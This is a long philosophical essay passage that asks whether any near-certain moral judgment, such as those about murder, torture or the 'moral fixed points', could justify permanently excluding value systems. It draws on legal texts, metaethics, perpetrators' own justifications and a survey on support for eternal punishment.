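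The disagreement was not new. Finnis describes how Augustine replied to Christians who wanted to expose secret heretics by lying to them. Augustine started from a claim his readers considered beyond challenge, that adultery is wrong even for the sake of a great good, and argued that lying is wrong in the same way. Some people in his day already thought that no deed was too evil to do if it would avoid a greater evil, and he admitted that such objections moved him. His starting point was certain enough for an argument addressed to fellow believers, but an exclusion criterion needs starting points that are also certain to people outside the author's church.

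Finnis argues that nobody can weigh all the good and bad consequences of a choice against each other without already relying on moral standards, and that a person who chooses to kill an innocent makes himself into someone who does such things. These serious arguments might persuade the visitor to refuse, but it is hard to see how they could make anyone sure enough to bar people permanently for thinking that the visitor should shoot.

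But the theologians were mainly arguing about exceptions, and people can be uncertain about the exceptions to a rule while being certain about ordinary cases. A proportionalist who would shoot one hostage to save twenty can be certain that it would be wrong to shoot him for amusement, since amusement is not a proportionate reason for killing anyone. So one can make a material norm more certain by narrowing it, for example from "never intentionally kill an innocent person" to "never kill an innocent person for amusement". This removes the doubts, but nearly everyone who denied the original norm accepts the narrower one. Any judgment that is both near-certain and contentful must be narrow enough to avoid the doubts but broad enough that somebody denies it.

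### What every culture agrees about killing

Some of the evidence that nobody rejects "murder is wrong" comes from anthropology. In a 1955 article, "Ethical Relativity: Sic et Non", Clyde Kluckhohn claimed that every culture has a concept of murder, which it distinguishes from execution, killing in war and other justifiable homicides. Many American anthropologists in the first half of the twentieth century emphasised how much moral codes differ. Santa Clara University's *Of Headhunters and Soldiers* quotes Ruth Benedict's description of cultures as "coexisting and equally valid patterns of life", and contrasts her with Kluckhohn, who is usually portrayed as a universalist.

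If Kluckhohn was right, people everywhere divide killings into those they forbid and those they allow. His claim does not specify where they draw the line, so they may still disagree about whether a man may kill his brother's killer, whether a stranger has the same protection as a neighbour, and who may order an execution.

Plutarch, citing Aristotle, reports that Spartan magistrates formally declared war on the helots, the people the Spartans had enslaved, each time they took office. The declaration meant that a Spartan who killed a helot would not be guilty of impiety. The Spartans evidently had something like a concept of murder, and they deliberately excluded the killing of helots from it. A universal rule against murder would not have protected helots, because the Spartans who killed them already accepted that rule and didn't think they were breaking it.

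Kluckhohn's claim may still support a judgment whose wording does not already contain a moral verdict. If every culture restricts killing somehow, then perhaps every culture denies that a man may kill any member of his own community whenever he feels like it. "It is wrong to kill one's neighbours whenever one feels like it" is not a tautology, and hardly anyone doubts it. It would still exclude none of the cultures Kluckhohn was describing, but because they all agree with it, not because of what its words mean. This helps an objector who has fallen back on premise 3.

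However, a claim about cultures cannot establish premise 3. Anthropologists' accounts of what a culture forbids describe its prevailing rules, and the judgment would be contentful if even one small sect rejected those rules. A list of concepts that all cultures share does not show whether such a sect exists, because that depends on what particular people believe.

### How a court or committee supplies the content

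Lawmakers often use words like these deliberately. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Governments that disagree about the death penalty can all sign a treaty with this wording. If "arbitrarily" means only "without adequate justification", no government has reason to object.

The Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the covenant, explained its reading of the article in 2018, in General Comment 36. It considers that a killing may be arbitrary even if national law authorises it, so it does not accept Hobbes's solution of letting each state's law decide. It takes arbitrariness to include elements such as injustice, lack of due process, and a lack of reasonableness, necessity or proportionality. This is not much progress yet, because people who disagree about which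 killings are arbitrary will also disagree about which are unjust or disproportionate.

The Committee does not consider killing in self-defence arbitrary if the attacker threatened imminent death or serious injury, no other method would have been adequate, and the defender used no more force than strictly necessary and directed it only at the attacker. The covenant also restricts the death penalty, where a country still has one, to "the most serious crimes". The Committee reads this as meaning only crimes of extreme gravity that involve intentional killing, which excludes drug offences.

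That last rule has plenty of content. Iran is a party to the covenant and has executed many people for drug offences. An Iranian prosecutor can sincerely agree that nobody should kill arbitrarily and still believe that hanging a heroin trafficker is a proportionate response to the deaths that heroin causes. Condemning him requires the Committee's rule as well as the article. A lawyer might be very confident that the Committee has read the covenant correctly, but it is much harder to be near-certain that no trafficker could ever morally deserve to die.

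The United Nations Convention against Torture has a similar gap. Its definition of torture excludes pain "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions". If "lawful" means permitted by national law, a government can stop flogging, or the torture of religious dissenters, from counting as torture by authorizing it in a statute, just as Hobbes's Spartans could stop taking from being theft. If "lawful" means permitted by international law, a statute is not enough, but somebody has to determine what international law permits. That law includes the Convention itself, so the argument risks being circular, because whether flogging is torture would depend on whether it is lawful, which would in turn depend on whether it is torture. United Nations human rights bodies have generally treated corporal punishment as unacceptable whatever national law provides. They reached that conclusion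 by judging the practice itself, since the word "lawful" could not settle it.

What counts as "unnecessary suffering" under laws protecting animals can depend heavily on the judge. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), English judges decided that it was cruel to saw the horns off grown cattle, even though farmers found dehorned cattle easier to keep. Judges in Scotland and Ireland had recently tolerated the same operation. All of them opposed needless cruelty, but they disagreed about whether a farmer's convenience and profit made this much pain necessary. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, gives courts more guidance. They must consider, among other things, whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether he had a legitimate purpose, and whether the suffering was proportionate to it. Judges still have to decide which purposes are legitimate.

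The American legal scholar Gary Francione argues in *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995) that courts usually decide this in the owner's favour. Because animals are property, he thinks, judges accept the owner's purpose and ask only whether the suffering helps to achieve it. A farmer may castrate animals without pain relief, as other farmers do, because that is a normal use of his property, but he breaks the law if he lets them starve through neglect, because that wastes it. "Unnecessary" then has roughly the fourth sense of "gratuitous", pain beyond what the purpose needs, which hardly any farmer has a reason to defend.

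In later work, Francione proposes a stricter reading. If the principle means anything, he argues, it must at least forbid making animals suffer for pleasure, amusement or convenience. But most people in rich countries could eat well without meat, and they eat it largely because they enjoy it. On this reading, most of them violate a principle they claim to accept. Because the strict reading has content, most people reject it or find some way to avoid its conclusion. It would be useless as a near-certain ground for excluding values, since it would exclude the values of most people.

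Francione is not trying to exclude anyone, though, and the shared principle is useful to him because it gives people a starting point for an argument, even if it is too vague to settle one. A person who has agreed that unnecessary suffering is wrong can hardly refuse to explain why the suffering of the animals she eats was necessary. She might change her mind when she finds that she can't. An official who tortures dissenters might also change his mind if his prisoner could get him to explain why they deserve it.

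### Where nobody accepts the interpreter

A court can rely on vague words because people accept its authority on other grounds. A legislature created it, its judges followed a known procedure, and someone who loses a case today may win one next year. The Human Rights Committee has less authority than a court. Its general comments do not bind governments, and governments sometimes dispute them, but they do so as parties to a covenant they chose to join. The Committee can also revise its views, as it did when it replaced two shorter comments from the 1980s with General Comment 36.

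The Catholic Church had an interpreter in this sense. A proportionalist who accepted the pope's authority had a reason to defer to the 1993 encyclical, even if he still thought his own arguments were better. A Buddhist who held the same view about the hostages had no such reason. The encyclical could therefore settle a question for some Catholics without making the answer more certain to anyone else.

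People who hold radically different values have no such body in common, and they would find it hard to create one to decide which values to exclude. Before agreeing to let a tribunal decide what counts as gratuitous torture, the official and his prisoner would each ask how it was likely to rule on the punishment of dissenters, and they would hope for opposite answers. They would then disagree about whom to appoint, for the same reasons that they disagree about how dissenters are treated in the cellar.

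Some rules need less interpretation because people can settle the details in advance. Forethought's proposed nightwatchmen would enforce a code that includes respect for property rights, and before anybody leaves, the settlers could agree on a register of who owns which star system. They could also agree on how much suffering counts as astronomical. Each party might accept these terms for its own reasons, as in a moral trade, and nobody would have to be near-certain that the register was just. But the parties would be agreeing as participants, and a value system that fails an exclusion criterion never gets to participate.

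Hobbes says that if someone refuses to accept majority rule when the others are founding a city, they may found it without him and keep the right to make war on him as an enemy. Hobbes's reason for obeying the ruler's interpretation was always that obedience brings peace, and he never claimed that rulers were especially likely to be right. The person outside the city does not get that peace, so this gives him no reason to accept the interpretation. Those who shut him out permanently would need to be sure that their reading of "murder" or "gratuitous" was correct, and the agreement of everyone inside could not give them that assurance.

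## Moral fixed points and the claim that they are not tautologies

People with opposed values may never agree on a judge, but perhaps the concept of wrongness settles a few cases without one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that it does in *The moral fixed points* (2014, *Philosophical Studies*). They list ten moral claims that they consider informative, yet true because of the nature of the concepts in them. If they are right, a moral judgment can be certain because of its concepts even when the description of the act contains no verdict, which would be a further reason to reject premise 2.

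They call the claims *moral fixed points*. For example, it is wrong to engage in the "recreational slaughter of a fellow person", to "humiliate others simply for pleasure", to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you, or to impose severe burdens on people simply because of their physical appearance. Milder examples are that there is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice, and that the interests of others are sometimes morally weightier than one's own.

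Cuneo and Shafer-Landau used the fixed points to defend moral nonnaturalism, not to exclude anybody. Moral nonnaturalism is the view that there are moral truths which natural facts alone do not make true. One standard objection to it is that evolution gave people whichever moral beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs were also true. They reply that this would be remarkable only if a moral system could in principle contain anything at all, and that the fixed points limit what it can contain.

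The claims are weaker than they first appear. "Wrong" means *pro tanto* wrong, or wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it. The claims also hold only for beings like us, who are mortal, feel pain and are capable of friendship and some sympathy, and only in worlds with roughly our natural laws. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau imagine a world in which people spontaneously regenerate soon after being killed, and they concede that killing there might not be even pro tanto wrong. This caveat is harmless in ordinary ethics, but it may matter more to someone who wants a rule for the next million years, since she can't be sure that everyone will still be mortal in the way people are now. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add that their list is incomplete and may contain mistakes.

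### True because of the concept of wrongness

For Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, a *conceptual truth* is a proposition that is true because of the nature of the concepts in it. They adopt the traditional view that a concept is an abstract way of thinking about something, not a word or an idea in anyone's head. Conceptual truths therefore differ from analytic truths, which depend on the meanings of words. On this view, concepts exist whether or not anyone ever uses them, so there may be concepts that nobody has discovered and conceptual truths that no sentence yet expresses.

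On this view, concepts have essences. Part of the essence of the concept *wrong* is that it applies to exactly the things that are wrong. Another proposed part is that whatever counts as the recreational slaughter of a person counts as wrong. This extends Foot's idea about "rude" to "wrong", which most philosophers treat as a word that could in principle apply to anything.

The description "unjustified torture" already implies that the act is wrong, but "recreational slaughter" does not. In "recreational slaughter is wrong", the concept *wrong* connects the act to the verdict. The claim therefore conflicts with some views about which acts are wrong, which is why the authors call the fixed points "hardly empty tautologies".

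Their best comparison is from epistemology. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time but does not know it. If "justified true belief is not enough for knowledge" is a conceptual truth, then a conceptual truth can surprise people who have long used the concept competently. Such people may also dispute a conceptual truth. Kyriacou's *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points* proposes a similar list of conceptual truths about knowledge, beginning with the claim that nobody can know something false. Kyriacou notes that Allan Hazlett has argued that the ordinary concept of knowledge does allow people to know something false.

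The comparison is a problem for anyone who wants certainty, because it implies that a claim can be a conceptual truth without being certain. Philosophers in 1950 could have been very confident that justified true belief was enough for knowledge, and they would have been denying a conceptual truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept that conceptual truths need not be certain. They think the fixed points are highly evident, but not maximally so, and that present evidence cannot rule out that they are among the propositions that seemed evidently true, even after long reflection, but turned out false.

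How, then, can anyone recognise a conceptual truth? The authors offer four marks:

1. If it is true, it is necessarily true.
2. It has "framework status", meaning that it helps to fix what the subject is. Someone who talks about God but denies that God is a perfect being is probably not using the concept that theists use.
3. Denying it bewilders people who have the relevant concepts. They quote Sharon Street, a critic of moral realism, who finds it "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of its captive mother is wrong.
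4. People can know it a priori, simply by understanding the concepts in it.

They treat these marks as evidence, not proof. They say less about how the essence of *wrong* comes to include anything about slaughter. To answer the objection that the concept includes nothing about human beings, they use the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between what belongs to a thing's nature directly and what belongs to it indirectly. The set containing only Socrates contains him by nature, and Socrates is human by nature, so it is indirectly part of the set's nature that it contains a human. Similarly, *wrong* applies only to the behaviour of rational agents, rational agents act on intentions, and ordinary human beings are necessarily agents of that kind. This chain connects wrongness with mortal creatures who feel pain, but not with killing them for sport, and the authors admit that the chain alone does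 not establish a fixed point.

Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, complains that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau never fully explain what it is for something to belong to the essence of a concept, and so never explain how anyone could know that it does. He reports that their later work defends the fixed points by arguing that denying them is implausible. If so, the theory relies on people being sure that recreational slaughter is wrong before they have inspected the concept of wrongness.

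We can apply the substitution test without settling any of this. "Slaughter" is a loaded word, but "it is wrong to kill a person for sport" is nearly as certain as the original, so the certainty did not depend on the loading. The claim that if acting justly is costless then, other things being equal, one should act justly does much worse on the test. "Justly" contains a verdict, much as "gratuitous" does, and Sidgwick's judge could accept the claim without learning who should inherit.

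### People who understand the concepts and still disagree

If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who denies one must have a conceptual deficiency. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe several kinds. A person might lack the concept of wrongness, fail to see that it applies to some standard cases, or think it does not apply to what one does to an out-group, such as people conquered in battle. Or they might understand the concept well enough but fail to acknowledge what it plainly implies.

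The awkward case for them is the *moral error theorist*, who thinks that moral talk presupposes moral properties and that no such properties exist. On this view nothing is wrong, roughly as nothing is sinful if there is no God. J. L. Mackie is its best-known defender. An error theorist can usually predict as well as anyone which acts other people will call wrong, and may hate cruelty as much as they do.

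*Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (Evers and Streumer 2016) uses a religious example to show that such people have made no conceptual mistake. Suppose a Christian believes that God rewards benevolence, and that a faith without this belief would not be Christianity. The belief has framework status, but it is not a conceptual truth, because it is false if God does not exist. The concepts could guarantee at most that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. By the same reasoning, the concept of wrongness could guarantee at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is, and an error theorist can accept that.

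Defenders of the fixed points might answer that "wrong" should not need an "if" when "bachelor" does not, since nobody feels the need to say "if anything is a bachelor, unmarried men are bachelors". Evers and Streumer reply that being a bachelor takes nothing more than being an unmarried man, whereas an act of slaughter is wrong only if wrongness also exists. They think the "if" version explains the four marks too. For example, denying a fixed point may be bewildering only because error theory is emotionally hard to accept.

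Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, objects more directly to the charge of deficiency. Error theorists and nonnaturalists agree about what moral concepts mean and disagree about what exists, so error theorists don't seem to have misunderstood the concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that error theorists follow a suspect method, because they give up highly evident moral claims on the strength of controversial philosophical ones. Ingram thinks philosophers normally work this way. They start from intuitions, look for a theory that vindicates them, revise the theory when it fails, and give up the intuitions only when nothing works. People have come to doubt free will and the reality of time in the same way, and nobody accuses them of lacking the concept of time.

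Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, tries to defend the charge of conceptual deficiency. He points out that Ingram offers no rival explanation of the four marks. He also suggests that error theorists grasp the fixed points intuitively and resist them only when they theorise, which makes them "meta-conceptually" deficient at most. The cause may be an intellectual vice, such as a stubborn attachment to a strict naturalism on which positing few entities matters more than saving the appearances.

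Ingram (2018) replies in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?* that a charge of vice without evidence is only name-calling. To show that error theorists have reasoned badly, one would first have to show that the fixed points are conceptual truths, which is the question in dispute. Error theory also doesn't require naturalism. A person could find moral properties too strange to believe in and still think that no natural science can capture conscious experience. Ingram seems to have the stronger argument, particularly since Kyriacou has already conceded that error theorists grasp the fixed points. That leaves only the accusation that they hold a false theory, which is an ordinary disagreement between philosophers.

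None of this should lower anyone's confidence that recreational slaughter is wrong. A person can have a credence of 0.5 in a theory about the essences of concepts and 0.9999 in the judgment the theory is meant to explain.

The debate does create a problem for the exclusion criterion, because error theorists exist and deny every item on the list. A criterion that bars anyone who denies that recreational slaughter is wrong would bar a gentle philosopher who would do a great deal to prevent it, but admit an official who tortures religious dissenters, because he does not deny that such slaughter is wrong. The "if anything is wrong" version would not bar error theorists, because they accept it. But they were the only actual deniers identified, so this version leaves no known person to exclude. Error theorists probably never counted as relevant deniers, since error theory concerns whether any values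 are correct and leaves open which values its believers will act on.

### What the list would exclude

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that nearly everyone, across times and cultures, endorses the fixed points. This helps them against people who argue from moral disagreement to moral scepticism. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the fixed points to exclude value systems, because few of the systems people have held would conflict with them.

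They do name one notorious person as someone who rejects the fixed points, Hermann Göring. They say he justified the slaughter he ordered by appealing to the ardent love of his people. But by his own account, then, he was not killing for recreation, so he could have agreed that recreational slaughter is wrong and still ordered the killings.

The trouble comes from the words "recreational", "simply" and "just because", each of which stipulates a motive that few doctrines profess. Suppose a revolutionary government makes landlords kneel in the square wearing paper hats while their former tenants insult them. According to its doctrine, humiliation breaks the pride of an exploiting class. Many people in the crowd enjoy the spectacle, and the leaders may enjoy it too, but the fixed point is about humiliating people *simply* for pleasure. The doctrine gives another reason, so its believers can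 accept the fixed point and still endorse the humiliation.

The qualifier "pro tanto" allows a second way to agree. Suppose a guard in one of the government's prisons humiliates people purely because he enjoys it. His superiors can admit that this is pro tanto wrong and still keep him on. They accept that there is a consideration against what he does, but think it is outweighed by the fact that frightened prisoners do not riot.

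The claim about torture is that it is pro tanto wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. The official has found dissenters inconvenient, but he says he tortures them because they lead others to damnation. If we delete the motive, the claim becomes "it is pro tanto wrong to torture others". He can still accept this and add that the souls he saves outweigh the wrong. If we also delete "pro tanto", we get "it is wrong to torture others", which he has to reject. But Steinhoff rejects it too, and a reader who finds his cases of self-defence difficult is no longer near-certain of it. As with the theologians' norms about killing, broadening the judgment gives it more content but makes it less certain.

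People can agree on every pro tanto claim in a dispute and still disagree completely about what to do. Swinburne gives the example of helping a depressed person to commit suicide. An opponent cites the value of human life and the chance of recovery, and an advocate cites the person's firm wish and the absence of harm to anyone else. Each may admit that the other's considerations have some weight, so the two may give identical answers to a questionnaire about pro tanto wrongs.

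Some people think that a consideration can be cancelled as well as outweighed. A magistrate who fines a speeding driver need not think that there is anything even slightly wrong with taking the money, and an official who tortures dissenters might think the same about inflicting pain he believes they deserve. He would then deny that it is pro tanto wrong to torture others, so that claim has content even though it includes "pro tanto". It is also more certain than the claim that torture is always wrong, since it leaves room for emergencies. But a criterion based on it would exclude this official and admit a colleague who tortures the same people in the same way but thinks there is something to regret about it, so the criterion would not keep torture out of the future.

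Cuneo and Shafer-Landau need the qualifiers because they wanted claims that every moral system has to include, and such claims must hold in any emergency and under any moral theory. They hope that people can reach further moral knowledge by ordinary inference from the fixed points. Perhaps one could infer from the wrongness of torturing people for being inconvenient that torturing them for heresy is also wrong. But the inference would need another premise, presumably that heresy is no better a reason for torture than inconvenience, and the official would reject that premise.

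Some items, such as the claim about physical appearance, have better prospects. Appearance is a feature of the victim, so an outsider can check the claim against the text of a law without guessing at anyone's feelings. In 1881 Chicago forbade people whose deformities made them "unsightly" to show themselves in the street. Apartheid South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 defined a white person partly by appearance, and other laws used the classification to decide where people could live and whom they could marry. These laws treated people who looked black worse than people who looked white, whatever their ability, which makes it hard to believe a defender who says that appearance was only a sign of ability. The defender would then have to deny the fixed point, abandon the laws, or fall back on the qualifier "pro tanto" and claim that public order outweighed the wrong.

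Without "pro tanto", the claim would be that it is wrong, all things considered, to impose severe burdens on people simply because of how they look. Most readers will be about as sure of this as of anything on the list, and a committed believer in a hierarchy of colour might deny it, depending on whether he thinks colour matters in itself or is evidence of something else.

The claim that the interests of others sometimes matter more morally than our own includes no motive and nothing that could be outweighed. It still has content, because ethical egoists, who think that each person ought to do what best serves his own interests, must deny it, and some followers of Ayn Rand are egoists of this kind. It is less clear that anyone should be near-certain of the claim. Sidgwick, who was not an egoist, never found a proof that it is irrational to put one's own happiness first. It is also odd to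 exclude egoists, since one who has no wish to hurt anybody could be an excellent partner in a moral trade. He might want very little beyond a comfortable planet.

### The rival who leaves morality

The people considered so far who might fail the criterion have all been arguing about morality, but someone could also decline to take part. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau compare normative systems to territories in an atlas, where the fixed points mark the border of morality. A set of norms that leaves out enough of them is not a mistaken morality but belongs to another territory, as prudence does. They ask why anyone should give allegiance to morality rather than to "schmorality", their name for a rival system that omits some central fixed points. They think this is an excellent question but decline to answer it, because it would need its own essay and every kind of moral realist faces it.

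In *Why Care About Moral Fixed Points?* (2016), David Killoren argued that the fixed points give nobody a reason to care about morality and are therefore irrelevant to what anyone should do. It is very hard to believe that the wrongness of slaughter is irrelevant in this way, so he concluded that the theory is in trouble. Kyriacou replied in *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the ‘Why Be Moral?’ Question* that if the fixed points exist, they necessarily matter to every rational agent, so anyone to whom they seem not to matter has failed to be rational.

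This would probably not impress the person it is about. Evers and Streumer describe an "anti-moralist" who lacks the concept of wrongness but has another, *wrong-anti*, which plays the same part in his life. He avoids what is wrong-anti and blames people who do it. He may consider it a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to stop people from slaughtering each other for fun. If we call him irrational, he can call us irrational-anti, and he can respond in the same way to every other such word.

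Most nonnaturalists think the world breaks this tie, because some acts really are wrong and nothing is really wrong-anti. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau may not be able to give this answer. If the concept *wrong* is enough to make the fixed points true, it is hard to see why the concept *wrong-anti* doesn't do the same for the anti-moralist's claims.

Street makes a related argument that other communities could have used their evaluative words for different properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is right. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), the philosopher Timothy Williamson answers by asking how a lack of disagreement between two groups could show that they are not both stating mind-independent truths. This may be a good defence of moral realism, but it does not help with exclusion, because if both groups speak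 truly about different things, neither has denied what the other believes.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reach much the same result when they discuss immoralists, people who celebrate power and the subjugation of the weak, as Nietzsche sometimes did. Suppose somebody sincerely calls recreational slaughter admirable. On their view, either he means morally admirable and has made a conceptual error, or he is using the word in a non-moral sense. In the second case, he and the moralist have no moral disagreement, although they still disagree about what to do. Swinburne objects more generally that if a list of approved claims defines the word "moral", then anyone with a different list is just using the word differently, and nobody can disagree about the items on it.

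An exclusion criterion based on the fixed points would therefore miss the person its designers have most reason to fear. This person can readily agree that recreational slaughter is morally wrong while not caring about morality.

The designers could reword the test so that it no longer mentions morality, and ask whether a value system denies that there is decisive reason not to slaughter people for recreation. A person who accepts that such killing is morally wrong, but sees no reason to be guided by that, does deny it. If such a person exists, the new judgment is not a tautology. Many people will be just as sure of it as they were of the old one, but they cannot explain why by appealing to the concept of moral wrongness, because this person agrees that the concept applies.

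## What people who endorse cruelty say they are doing

Premise 3 is that no actual value system denies the near-certain judgments. This hardly needs evidence when the judgment is that unjustified torture is wrong, since someone who approves of torture will think it justified. A stronger version of the premise also covers judgments that describe the act without a moral term like "unjustified", such as "it is wrong to torture people for pleasure". This version is a factual claim about what people believe, and one could refute it by finding people who approve of extreme cruelty and give no reason for it except that they enjoy it.

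### Duty and desert

Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and its concentration camps, gave a secret speech to senior SS officers in Poznań on 4 October 1943. He told them plainly that he was talking about the extermination of the Jewish people. In *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, an extract published by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he claims a "moral right" and a duty to destroy a people "that wanted to destroy us". He praises the officers for staying decent while they did it. He also says that SS men who stole from the victims will die, because nobody had the right to enrich himself by even a cigarette.

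In the same speech in which he defended genocide, Himmler told the officers that Germans would never be brutal or heartless where it was not necessary. So he accepted something very close to "gratuitous cruelty is wrong."

The SS even had a rule against sadism. In October 1942 Himmler's staff told SS judges that men who shot Jews without orders should normally go unpunished if their motives were purely political, but could be charged with murder or manslaughter if their motives were selfish, sadistic or sexual. In May 1943 an SS court in Munich sentenced an officer named Max Täubner to ten years in prison for unauthorised and exceptionally cruel killings in Ukraine. The judges said they were not punishing him for killing Jews, whom they thought Germany had to exterminate, but they considered his cruelty unworthy of a German. The SS tolerated an enormous amount of sadism in its camps, and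 Himmler later pardoned Täubner, so the rule is weak evidence of how SS men behaved. But premise 3 concerns what people approve of, and a criterion that barred everyone who approves of killing for pleasure would have admitted the judges who convicted Täubner.

Himmler's listeners had already taken part in the killing, so he had no need to deceive outsiders, though he may have wanted to reassure his own men. Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Himmler as sincere. Bennett says that a person has a morality if he sincerely assents to a set of principles and tries to live up to them, however rotten they are. He quotes Himmler telling his doctor, Felix Kersten, that killing the Jews would be a great burden for him to bear. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to an inner conflict. Kersten exaggerated his own part in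 other events, so his testimony needs some caution, but it is consistent with the speech. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims and that his morality overcame it.

Himmler's argument also depended on a false belief, that the Jews were trying to destroy Germany. Correcting it might not have changed his mind, since people who hate a group can usually find another accusation.

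Himmler talked differently about Russians. In a passage that Bennett quotes, he says that if 10,000 Russian women collapse from exhaustion while digging an antitank ditch, he cares only whether the ditch gets finished. He doesn't claim that the women deserve it or threatened anyone. He apparently thinks he owes them little or no justification, so he would deny that it is wrong to work foreigners to death for a ditch. This is a more promising kind of counterexample to premise 3 than his remarks about the Jews.

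Bennett thinks that Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian in New England, had an even worse morality than Himmler, although Edwards tortured nobody. Edwards believed that God condemns many people to eternal agony and that they deserve it. According to Bennett, he did not think that this was right because God wanted it. He thought that God wanted it because it was right, and he gave an argument:

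1. A punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime.
2. God is infinitely excellent, so any crime against him is infinitely bad.
3. Eternal damnation is an infinitely bad punishment.
4. Therefore, eternal damnation is exactly the right punishment for a crime against God.

Edwards was careful to add that this punishment is "no more than infinite". He evidently agreed that pain beyond what justice requires would be wrong, which is one meaning of "gratuitous torture is wrong". A critic could reply that a crime does not become worse in proportion to the excellence of its victim, or that a finite creature cannot do infinite wrong, but it would not help to point out that gratuitous pain is wrong.

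Edwards also thought that the saints in heaven would rejoice when they saw the damned suffer, partly because the contrast would make them more aware of their own happiness. This is closer to cruelty for pleasure, but he did not say that God damns people to entertain the saints. He thought their joy was fitting because God has no love or pity for the damned. He could therefore agree that torturing people for pleasure is wrong, while denying that it is always wrong to enjoy someone else's torment.

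### How much violence is moral in the perpetrator's eyes

Himmler and Edwards could explain themselves unusually well, but the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think more ordinary violence has moral motives too. In *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, a chapter of their book *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they propose that perpetrators hurt or kill people to make a relationship what they think it ought to be. For example, a father might beat a disobedient son to restore the authority he thinks a father should have.

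Fiske and Rai draw on other people's research into initiation rites, robbery, torture, war and ethnic cleansing across many cultures and periods, including thousands of interviews with violent offenders. They insist that they are describing what motivates people at the time, not the excuses people make later. Interviews are weak evidence for that, because offenders give them after the violence, when they have had time to think of excuses and have reason to make them.

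The anthropologist Chris Knight (2015), reviewing *Virtuous Violence* for Times Higher Education, complains that the book lumps together a vast range of practices. On its theory, even a bank robber who fires his gun is probably trying to raise his moral standing among his peers or get even with somebody. The chapter *Rape* argues that many rapists also have moral motives by the book's definition. That definition seems too broad to explain violence. A man may feel that a woman has insulted him and ought to suffer for it without holding a considered view that rape is permissible, and he may think the next morning that he did something terrible.

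The theory is also less sweeping than its slogan. In another chapter, *The prevailing wisdom*, Fiske and Rai say that people typically have many motives at once, some pushing them toward violence and some away from it. A man who beats his son to restore his authority may also enjoy it. The objector can accept this, because he needs to claim only that people who approve of violence can nearly always give a reason for it besides enjoyment, and the book has many examples of such reasons.

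The psychologist Roy Baumeister reached a similar view in *Evil* (1997). He calls the idea that wrongdoers hurt innocent people for fun "the myth of pure evil", and thinks victims find it natural because they cannot see what else the perpetrator had to gain. He attributes most violence to greed or ambition, wounded pride, and idealism. He thinks sadism is much rarer, and guesses from scattered reports by soldiers, criminals and torturers that about one perpetrator in twenty gets real pleasure from hurting people. Even a figure five times higher would only slightly weaken premise 3, because a man can enjoy cruelty without believing that his enjoyment justifies it.

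Greed is a harder case for Fiske and Rai than for the objector. David Althaus and colleagues (2026) judge in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that fanatical ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. One of their two exceptions is the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed. A commenter on their essay added the Mongols, who in his view wanted an empire and did not consider their enemies evil. These motives are hard to call moral. But people who kill for rubber or land have a purpose, so they need not think purposeless killing is acceptable. Like Himmler with his ditch, they may think the victims don't matter much.

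### Who would create a hell

Althaus and colleagues also surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how many people approve of endless punishment. Participants rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with the statement that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They also rated the statements that the world should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" and that they would create such a system if they could.

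Agreement alone was not enough for the main result. Participants also had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and to say that at least 1% of the world's people deserve such pain forever, which would be more than 80 million people. The shares who met all three conditions were:

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
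|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

One of the authors puts China at roughly 16–19% across such statements, so China is probably near the bottom of each range in the right-hand column. Most Chinese participants were atheists or agnostics, which suggests that support for endless punishment does not require belief in God.

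These percentages come from the 1,084 people who passed the researchers' data quality checks. The researchers excluded people who failed one of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age, or badly contradicted themselves about how many people deserve bliss and how many deserve agony. In Pakistan only 13% of participants passed. Of those, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever" and only 10.5% met all three conditions, so many people who endorse hell in one answer apparently don't endorse it in the next.

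Readers had doubts about the data. One noticed in a supplementary table that a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. He suspected that somebody had mixed up the results or that many people had answered at random. An author replied that the table covered all 2,980 participants, including the inattentive ones, and that the figure fell from 58% to 10% in the filtered sample. This only partly satisfied the reader, who thought that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, those who passed the checks might still be less careful than the British and American participants.

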